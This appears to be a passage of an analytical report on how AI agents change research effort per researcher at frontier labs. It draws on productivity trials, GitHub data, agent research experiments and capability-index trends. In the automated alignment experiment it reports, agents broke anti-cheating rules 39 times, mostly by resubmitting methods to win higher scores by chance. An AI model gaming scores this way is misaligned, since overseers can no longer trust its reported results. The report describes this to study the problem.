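| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
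| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the trial alone doesn't establish that AI helped. METR still thinks that AI probably helped and that the estimates are too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those who took part told METR they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that would take AI two hours but take him twenty.

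A trial can miss most of the gain from AI if developers withhold a few of the tasks that AI speeds up most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and a ninth that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. Together, the nine tasks take 36 hours without AI and 16.4 with it, a speed-up by a factor of 2.2. If the developer withholds the ninth task, the trial measures a speed-up by a factor of only 1.1.

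The study had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without it. Some worked on something else while an agent ran, and then couldn't say how long they had spent on the task.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside re-analysis, starts from an overall speed-up of 6 percent and finds effects between 5 and 25 percent, depending on the tasks and developers considered. Deliberately choosing values that favour AI raises the overall estimate to 20 percent. This is a sensible test of how much selection could matter, but reweighting the tasks in the data can't add the ones that developers never submitted.

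METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and a design in which each developer works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last design would stop developers from withholding individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. A frontier lab would face the same problem more severely. Its researchers use agents more than almost anyone, and a month without them would set the lab's research back considerably if the agents are as useful as it believes. This kind of trial therefore becomes harder to run as agents increase productivity more.

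### Faster work and more valuable work

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about speed and value, which polls usually mix up. The median respondent said their recent tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. The survey also asked in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

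Both answers can be correct. Suppose a researcher used to complete ten analyses in a 40-hour week, at four hours each. With AI, each takes three hours, which leaves her ten hours a week. She spends them on 20 dashboards, which take half an hour each with AI and would have taken ten hours each without it. Each dashboard is worth a fifth as much as an analysis. Her week's work would have taken 240 hours without AI, so she is six times as fast by that measure. The work is worth as much as 14 analyses, or 1.4 times its previous value. On the original ten analyses alone, she is 1.33 times as fast. In a May 2026 note on task substitution, METR distinguishes the same three measures and shows that they can differ substantially. The gain in value is the most useful of the three for converting headcount into research effort, since effort means useful work.

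Even the value figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between perception and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. In the two cases where it could inspect the public results, it was confident that the respondents had overstated the gain. The median respondent put the gain at 1.3x for March 2025, when the trial was measuring a slowdown, although the respondents and the trial's participants were mostly different people doing different work.

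### A company that tried to double its output

Company records include people who would not agree to give up AI for an experiment. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review before it is added to the product.

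The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, which is 2.09 times as many. The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, which implies that the number of active developers grew by about 50 percent. An outsider with a perfect staff list would therefore have seen that 50 percent growth but not the tripling of submitted work.

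It is less certain how much of the increase AI caused. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, much as Anthropic did with its own engineers. Their main estimate is that output rose by a factor of 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods, which used only people who had not yet adopted AI as controls, gave average gains of 14 and 18 percent, neither significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. This uncertainty matters little for correcting a headcount, because whatever caused the factor of 2.09, the correction depends on whether a pull request in 2026 represented as much useful work as one in 2025.

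The data don't suggest that people split their work into smaller pieces, though the public target gave them a motive to. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The data don't show whether the additional features were worth having.

The extra code increased review work faster than the number of reviewers grew, and each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Merge rates were roughly flat, slipping from 91 to 85 percent, and reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not rise as a share of pull requests. The flat merge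 rate is weak evidence of quality, as He and colleagues acknowledge, because reviewers who check less also reject less. Reverts are more informative, but they don't reflect defects that nobody has noticed yet.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern in AI developers' public code, using repositories from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the share was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with a trace. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, so a few people with many unreviewed changes may account for it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", apparently because they run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

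He and colleagues consider their company an unusually favourable site because it did not limit spending on AI tools, and they treat their results as an upper bound for the industry. A frontier lab could easily exceed that bound. The company's developers spent an average of $856 a month on Claude Code in April 2026, and by August the median OpenAI researcher was using over $856 worth of AI in two days, at customer prices. But the company was adding features to customer-support software, not running experiments with unpredictable results. The gain was 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022 and a statistically insignificant 12 percent in older ones, so two labs with identical agents could gain different amounts.

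### From written code to finished products

Pull requests are an intermediate step. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the gains further, using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, before AI use was so widespread. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, increased their activity by these factors:

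| Stage | Growth factor |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent, but releases, which are packaged versions that others can install, rose by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a chain of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with human work such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these two inputs, which makes them strong complements.

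In the constant-elasticity formula, this value corresponds to a ρ of −3. With equal weights and unchanged human work, doubling the input from the previous stage then raises a stage's output by 21 percent, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26 percent. The measured gains are larger because the real stages don't have equal weights and agents also help with some of the later ones. Once the supply of code has doubled, a one percent increase in human work at the next stage raises that stage's output by about 0.89 percent. The number of people at that stage would be a good guide to how much the whole chain can produce, even if it were almost useless for estimating how much code the developers were writing.

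Complementarity may not explain the whole decline. AI tools tend to write long code, so part of the 17-fold increase in lines was probably never useful work. But developers may also put more into each release, in which case the factor of 1.3 understates the gain. A study of 160,000 developers, described in *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), also suggests that the volume of AI code is a poor guide to output. It estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of Python functions in the United States and that this had raised output, measured in code contributions, by 3.6 percent.

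Demirer and colleagues also looked at four application marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new applications appeared in most of them, but total use of new applications in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not increase in any. Either many of the additional applications were poor, or users had no time to discover them. The second explanation doesn't apply to research, because a frontier lab doesn't have to win customers for an internal experiment. The relevant measure for a lab is how many of its additional experiments lead to a better model, which GitHub data doesn't show. The study also leaves out software that companies use only internally, which would include most of a lab's research code.

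Epoch AI used the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to estimate how many hours of effort each contributor's daily work represented. Among 41 collaborators, the share of working days with at least 12 hours' worth of work rose from 7 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 25 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The share with at least 24 hours' worth rose from 0.7 to 8.2 percent. Epoch AI calls the result suggestive, not causal, because nobody knows how long the same work would have taken engineers without AI. The figures are also weak evidence about OpenAI's research, because Codex is a product.

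### Agents on open-ended research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tables is given data unlike the kind it was built to handle. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented chips to write a publishable paper on each question. It couldn't look up the answers because the original papers were not public. Each original paper's authors, who had spent months on the same problem, then graded the results.

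The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents then abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. On the persona question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers that the agents consulted pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol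 and OpenAI's own agent software used up its budget in about two days and failed in similar ways.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have affected how they designed the test and read the logs. They released most of the material so that others can check their work.

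The experiment's more important limitation for interpreting headcount is that the agents worked almost alone. At a frontier lab, a researcher would probably have noticed after five hours that the agent was giving up on a good idea, and told it to run a larger experiment. If half an hour of advice would have been enough for the project to succeed, effort per researcher could be very high even though an unaided agent fails. If the researcher would have had to redo the thinking, the agent saved only the engineering time. The experiment can't distinguish these cases. Labs may also have better agents than Claude Opus 4.8.

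### Agents on research problems with a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did far better when its attempts at a problem were scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had it try to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in AI models, including deception and flattering agreement with the user. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results. Each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score on several safety benchmarks and tried again. The rules excluded methods that damaged the model's general abilities or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

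In all ten cases, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the ten behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea in all seven cases, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. At the paper's estimate of $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for 6.4 hours would cost about $130 in model time, plus the cost of chips. One researcher working the full eight hours cost $1,200.

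The comparison favored the agents, which could test and revise their ideas, while the researchers had to submit theirs untested. In three of the seven cases, no human idea both preserved general abilities and scored above zero, a problem that a researcher would normally discover in the first trial run and try to fix. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even if 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through random noise, the top score would be expected to lie more than 2.5 standard deviations above their true quality. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They add that researchers at frontier labs, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas.

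In a second comparison, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. In this setting, another researcher who contributed ideas would have added almost nothing. But people had chosen the ten behaviours, checked the benchmarks and written the rules against cheating. Of the 1,601 proposed methods, 39 broke those rules, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance.

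The test closest to a frontier lab's own work used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The score covers only ten behaviours, and the early version had already received some relevant training. The result doesn't show that the agent replaced most of the work done by Anthropic's alignment staff, who also have to find problems that no benchmark yet measures.

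### Which researchers are still worth counting

The two research experiments used the same model, so its general ability can't explain why one succeeded and the other failed. The agents' software, the number of agents and the standard of success all differed, but automatic scoring would favour agents regardless. Suppose one idea in twenty works. A program that scores ideas automatically has a more than 99.9 percent chance of finding one that works among 150, without anyone watching. If a researcher must instead spend two hours judging each idea, finding the first that works takes an average of 40 hours of the researcher's time, even though the agents' ideas are just as good.

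*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that important parts of alignment research are vague and hard to supervise, so agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Automatic scores can also mislead, so someone still has to decide whether they measure the right thing. METR's *Notes* report a March 2026 finding that the maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the agent-written code that passed the tests in a popular coding benchmark.

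These results suggest that a count should focus on researchers who choose problems, design evaluations and judge results, because their number probably limits how much useful work a lab can get from its agents. The number of people who write experimental code or tune a method towards a fixed score is a much poorer guide, since agents can multiply that work at low cost. Suppose a lab has 400 researchers of the first kind and 600 of the second. If it lets 300 of the second group go and hires 100 more people to judge results, its headcount falls by a fifth, while its capacity for the work that agents do worst rises by a quarter.

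The boundary between the groups will move, because labs have a strong incentive to turn open-ended problems into scored ones. He and colleagues' company shows that an organisation can hand over even its reviewing to AI agents once people can't keep up. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development is open-ended. Outsiders also have trouble separating the two kinds of work, because most researchers do both in the same week under the same job title.

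## Comparing the pace of AI progress with growth in staff

One way to estimate how productive a whole frontier lab has become is to compare how fast its models improve with how fast its staff grows. Studies of individual developers and projects can't establish lab-wide productivity. If progress speeds up and hiring doesn't, agents may be supplying effort that headcount leaves out. But progress per researcher falls in many fields even without automation, so the comparison needs a baseline that accounts for that decline.

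### Research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use this measure:

research productivity = growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

Suppose 1,000 researchers improve a technology by 30 percent a year. If the field grows to 3,000 researchers and the technology still improves at the same rate, research productivity has fallen to a third. The researchers may be as able and hard-working as before, but the easy improvements have gone. Bloom and colleagues found such declines in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Keeping up the doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

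Dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker gives an effective number of researchers. At a lab that spends as much on agents as on salaries, this method would count the agents as additional researchers. If an analyst divides the pace of progress by headcount instead, any useful work the agents do appears as higher productivity per person. Headcount is therefore the better divisor for detecting effort that a staff list misses, although productivity per person can also rise for other reasons.

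### How fast models and algorithms improve

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) is a convenient measure of progress. It combines 37 benchmarks into a single score (Todd, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). The best score has risen by a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year since 2024.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that total staff at frontier labs doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. Because progress stayed at a constant number of points a year, research productivity per person fell each year to between a third and a half of its previous level. Automation would suggest the opposite, with output growing faster than headcount.

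The index also reflects training compute. In the paper's calibration, a model trained with ten times as much compute scores about 15 points higher, so a typical year's progress matches the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, so better algorithms account for the remaining factor of 2 to 2.5. This split is rough, because few reliable figures exist for the training compute of models since 2024.

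Direct estimates of algorithmic efficiency vary more. Efficiency doubles when training a model of a given ability takes half as much compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates a threefold yearly gain for pretraining, the main first stage of training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates yearly gains of 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (Ho, 2026) estimates a tenfold yearly gain for the whole training process, including later stages. The tenfold figure is hard to reconcile with the ECI trend unless a gain in efficiency raises scores less than an equal gain in computing power. Otherwise, algorithms alone would account for all 15 points, leaving none for growth in computing power.

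AI progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures of progress, including the ECI. The best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. The speed-up seems to have come from this new kind of model, before agents did much of the labs' work.

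### Anthropic's test for a doubling

Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy by testing whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. It compares the slope of its models' scores on its own version of the ECI before and after a chosen date. It must also judge how much of any change AI caused.

The word "sustained" matters because a single strong model can distort the measured rate of progress. Suppose a lab gains 15 points a year for ten months, then releases a model that is 8 points better than one from two months earlier. Measured over the last two months, the rate is 48 points a year, over three times the old pace. Over the full year, the lab gained 20.5 points, which is less than 1.4 times the old pace.

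Anthropic found in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it hadn't met the test. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 or more in that card and at about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. METR raised the estimate to 1.9 (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) in its November assessment, after adding recent internal models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of those models between July and October and hadn't released them. An outsider who followed only public models would have seen little sign of the change.

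METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Researchers estimate that increased use of AI in research could account for about 80 percent of it, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). That would be 0.72 of the additional 0.9 in METR's ratio, so AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.72 times the old one. Anthropic would narrowly fail its test on these central figures, but the confidence interval extends well beyond a doubling, so it is consistent with Ajeya Cotra's view that the company has crossed the threshold.

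The pace of AI progress can double even as progress per employee falls. METR's earlier rate covers March 2024 to October 2025 and its later rate covers the following year, so the midpoints of the two periods are about 15 months apart. If Anthropic's staff grew 2.5-fold a year throughout, the company had about 3.2 times as many people in the later period. With progress 1.9 times as fast, progress per person would then be about 0.6 times its earlier level.

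That calculation includes progress from larger training runs. Computing power supplied about two thirds of the old trend, by the rough division above. If it supplied the same amount in the later period, progress from algorithms rose by a factor of 3.7, from 0.33 to 1.23 on a scale where the old total is 1. Algorithmic progress per person would then be about 1.2 times its old level. Across METR's confidence interval, that figure ranges from 0.8 to 2 times, and the two-thirds share comes from industry trends rather than Anthropic's own records.

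Even constant progress per person would break with the past, when labs doubled or tripled their staff each year just to keep the pace steady. This is the best sign so far in the progress data that research effort at one lab has grown faster than its headcount. But it depends on a company's private index and on a report from which the company removed much of the evidence.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself

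*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating if staff and computing power stopped growing. In its model, that requires the product of three terms to exceed 1:

return to research × effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper assumes that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. Multiplying efficiency by about 2.7 (one natural-log unit) adds 6.5 ECI points. The condition therefore holds if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

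For comparison, the paper spreads the fourfold gain that Anthropic's researchers reported for Claude Mythos Preview over the 16 ECI points gained since early 2025. The result is about 9 percent per point, which suggests that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining. The paper says the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the gain per point is probably increasing. Two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration very loose in their note for METR.

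The result depends heavily on which estimate of algorithmic efficiency goes into the first term. The table keeps the paper's other values and gives the required gain in log points, where 0.15 is roughly 15 percent:

| Source of the efficiency estimate | Yearly gain | Return to research | Required gain in effort per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5× | 0.37 | 0.42 |
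| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier | 2.5× | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Ho | 10× | 2.10 | 0.07 |

With Ho's tenfold estimate, the requirement falls below the paper's 9 percent, and the same model would find that the feedback already sustains itself.

If headcount undercounts the agents' effort, it also makes a self-sustaining acceleration look closer than it is. The paper assumes that effort tripled partly because staff did, but it also reports that the share of OpenAI's research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. If effort was growing ninefold a year while efficiency tripled, the return to research was only 0.5 and the requirement is 31 percent rather than 15 percent.

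In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the feedback would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The paper's own figures, 15 and 9 percent, imply a gap of less than twofold. The treatment of labour could explain part of the difference, since making researchers more productive raises total effort by less when much of the research budget goes to chips. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, the 9 percent becomes 3 percent, and the gap grows to fivefold.

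Naam also argues that the level of automation has risen while the rate of progress hasn't. The steady ECI trend for public models supports him. But progress needs ever more effort to keep the same pace, so a steady rate doesn't show that agents contributed nothing. They could have supplied part of the added effort, and progress might have slowed if the labs had relied on hiring alone.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents complete with 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October than prominent forecasts implied. METR later found an acceleration at Anthropic, which contradicts Naam for that company, at least on benchmarks. The two findings could both be right, since Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google and little or nothing from Anthropic. METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified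 tasks, which a program or a language model can grade, and real research work is often messier.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed in September 2026 that progress had been much faster since the summer. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes his essay's call to slow the pace of improvement. The rise in estimates from at least 1.5 to 1.9 fits his claim, but METR dates the start of the acceleration to October 2025. Three months is also too short a period to measure a trend reliably. At 15 points a year, the public index rises by less than four points in a normal summer, and one unusually good model could add that much. The public index can't be used to refute his claim either, because he had seen models that the public hadn't.

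KSL also reports that METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public one understated the acceleration. But according to the version of the story on NewsBreak, METR acknowledged that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

### Why the comparison can't isolate AI's contribution

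More computing power could still be speeding up progress even if training compute hasn't grown faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. A lab that doubled its experiments could improve its algorithms faster without training larger models, and anyone comparing scores with staff would credit the gain to its researchers or their agents.

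Computing power can also make algorithms look better than they are. Analysts usually estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency as the improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain. But Gundlach and colleagues found that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in large models. An algorithm might save nothing in a small training run but three quarters of the computing power in a large one. Its measured benefit then rises when the lab buys more chips, even if nobody does more research.

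Diminishing returns also complicate the comparison, because pace increases proportionally less than effort. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five researchers who had worked at leading AI companies. Asked to imagine 30 digital copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, they guessed that this 900-fold increase in labour would speed up progress by a factor of only 2 to 20, mainly because experiments would still need computing power. If the elasticity of pace with respect to labour is constant, these guesses imply a value between 0.10 and 0.44.

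With those elasticities, researchers who were 12 times as productive, as Anthropic's employees estimated in October 2026, would make progress only 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR said an acceleration in the same range wouldn't surprise it. The match may be a coincidence, and five people's guesses from 2024 are weak evidence. But they suggest that the pace could double while effort per researcher grew much more than twofold, so an outsider can't infer the growth in effort directly from the growth in scores.

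The effect of agents may also be temporary. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) predicts that a lab with a new agent will make several quick gains and then run out of easy ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes similar spurts when AI can improve only part of a system. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power. If agents cut the computing power needed for one of them to a tenth, the total falls to 55% of what it was, and training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Further improvements to that process alone could never make training more than twice as efficient as it was originally.

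Even an accurate measurement of the current pace wouldn't show whether the feedback is strong. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one for an epidemic. Above 1, small improvements lead to larger ones in later generations of models, and below 1 their effects die out. A lab can pass 1 before any acceleration is visible, and it can progress rapidly below 1 if something else, such as heavy spending on chips, drives the progress.

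The delay between research and results adds another error. If staff grow 2.5-fold a year and research takes six months to affect a model's scores, the lab has about 1.6 times as many people when it tests the model as when it did the work. Dividing by current headcount would then understate productivity by more than a third. Benchmarks also become less informative as models approach full marks. An index can add harder ones, but these may test different abilities, so a change in slope may partly reflect the change of tests.

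In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) criticise the data and models behind estimates that compare AI progress with growth in staff. The headcount data often cover a company's entire staff, and the models rely on past relationships holding when AI does more of the research. An experiment could randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, but this would be expensive for a frontier lab.

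### Research outside the labs

The NanoGPT speedrun, a small public project, allows a more direct comparison of effort and output. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the work involved. According to The Decoder, both methods produced an estimate of about 16 hours of human work for each one percent gain in speed, and most of the contributors' time went into ideas that failed.

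A 33-fold gain equals about 350 gains of one percent, so at an estimated 16 hours each, the whole project would have taken about 5,600 hours, or less than three years of full-time work by one person. METR considers the 16-hour estimate very uncertain. It also had six AI models work independently on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each, and they made only small contributions. The project is much smaller than frontier research, but it has an estimate of hours worked that includes the failures, which the labs' public figures lack.

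Academic papers cover far more researchers. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, analysed about 20 years of records from a large preprint server and found little sign of a general surge in output. Papers on artificial intelligence more than quadrupled in recent years, but they were an outlier, and part of the growth came from researchers studying language models rather than using them to work faster. Papers per active author rose smoothly, with no jump after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

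The trend in papers per author depends on how one divides credit. Among people who had posted papers before 2020, the number per person rose sharply when each author got full credit for every paper. When Brand split the credit for each paper among its authors, the number was lower and nearly flat. If three researchers each write a paper alone, each has one paper, but if all three sign all three papers, each has three, although the group has produced no more research. The rise therefore reflected larger teams more than higher output per person.

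Brand also looked for gains in quality by having GPT-5.4 check 4,800 mathematical proofs. He reasoned that if authors were using AI to review their work, AI would find fewer errors in it. The error rate didn't fall, and if anything it rose in 2025, which suggests that many academics weren't yet using AI for even this fairly simple task. Brand mentions that private labs may have had most of the gains, though he is sceptical of such explanations. He adds that frontier models may still cost too much for many academics. His figures are therefore better evidence about research in universities than about research in labs whose staff can use large amounts of agent time.

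## How to tell whether headcount still works, and what to count beside it

Each of the three ways headcount can fail as a proxy for research effort would leave different traces in a lab's records. Outsiders can't see most of those records. Every trace could also have a cause unrelated to agents, so an analyst should decide beforehand which other causes to rule out.

### Effort per researcher rising at every lab

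The clearest sign that headcount no longer measures research effort well would be that researchers at several labs need less of their own time for the same work. To measure this, a lab would need to record how many human hours each task on a fixed list takes, including time spent instructing and checking agents. It could draw 50 tasks from Epoch AI's list and repeat the measurement every year. If the tasks took its researchers 300 hours in one year and 120 in the next, effort per researcher on those tasks rose by a factor of 2.5.

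The list has to stay fixed because researchers choose what to hand over to agents. In a November 2026 update, OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate on tasks worth two to four hours of human work rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. But the rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs and serves models. Agents given equal numbers of these two kinds of task would succeed at 52 percent of them. If monitoring rose to three quarters of the tasks, the same agents would succeed at 66 percent. OpenAI warns that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the increase it reported, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

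Even a fixed list of human tasks could leave out most of what future AI systems do. Epoch AI notes that these systems might make progress in ways that don't resemble today's research at all.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes human hours per task, so outsiders have to rely on figures for agent use. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports that the median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, while the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many as in November. Growth this fast partly reflects a low starting point, and the figures don't show how many of the tokens were useful.

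More computing power is the main alternative explanation for a fall in human hours. With more chips, runs finish sooner and researchers spend less time monitoring them, even if no agent is involved. An auditor could check this by looking at tasks that need few chips, such as designing an evaluation or interpreting finished results. If human hours fell just as much on those tasks, extra chips are unlikely to be the cause.

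### Labs of similar size drawing apart

If two labs have similar staff and computing power but very different effort per researcher, the lab with more effort per researcher should improve its models faster year after year, so the gap between the labs should keep growing. A single lucky idea could also put a lab ahead, but after that one jump the two labs would improve at about the same rate.

The comparison needs figures for research staff, research computing and model scores from both labs, defined the same way. A single lab can't supply these, nor can an auditor who visits only one. A government or treaty body that collected the same figures from every lab could make the comparison, although it would also need scores for unreleased models.

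Anthropic's progress may have sped up more than OpenAI's, but the available figures don't establish this. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian press account of the November update, OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 1.2 times Epoch AI's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024, though OpenAI cautions that its models score higher on its internal version. METR's central estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times the company's earlier pace. But Lorica reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. At the bottom of that range, Anthropic would have sped up no more than OpenAI. Outsiders also don't know whether the two companies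 have similar research staffs or computing power, so even a clear difference in pace wouldn't show a difference in effort per researcher.

### People leaving and agents stopping

If a lab's output holds steady after many researchers leave or move to other work, its effort may no longer depend much on headcount. If output falls when the lab stops its agents but keeps its staff, the agents were supplying effort that headcount leaves out. The second result can occur without the first, because agents that do much of the work may still depend on people.

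For the earlier example of a lab with 19 workdays of agent labour per human workday, the constant-elasticity formula gives these losses of effort:

| Change | People and agents are substitutes (ρ = 0.5) | People and agents are complements (ρ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the staff leave, agents unchanged | 11% | 49% |
| Half the agents stop, staff unchanged | 42% | 5% |

Halving the number of agents would therefore be a good test. Switching all of them off would be a worse one, because people would go back to doing the agents' work themselves, which the formula doesn't allow for.

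Such a test requires the dates when people left each team or agents stopped running, and some measure of the team's output before and after. Only the lab has these records. Outsiders mostly hear about departures of well-known researchers, who are the least typical cases.

A team's output can stay steady after people leave because work already under way takes months to finish, colleagues work longer hours for a while, or those who left may have been contributing little. Parental leave would make a better test than resignations, since its timing depends less on how well someone's research is going. The lab would have to follow the team for longer than the usual delay between research and results.

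Outages of the agent service are the closest thing to a random shutdown because they come without warning, but they end quickly, which limits what one can learn from them. Researchers may postpone agent work until the service returns, so output could collapse for a day but hardly change over the week. An auditor should therefore compare whole weeks with and without an outage.

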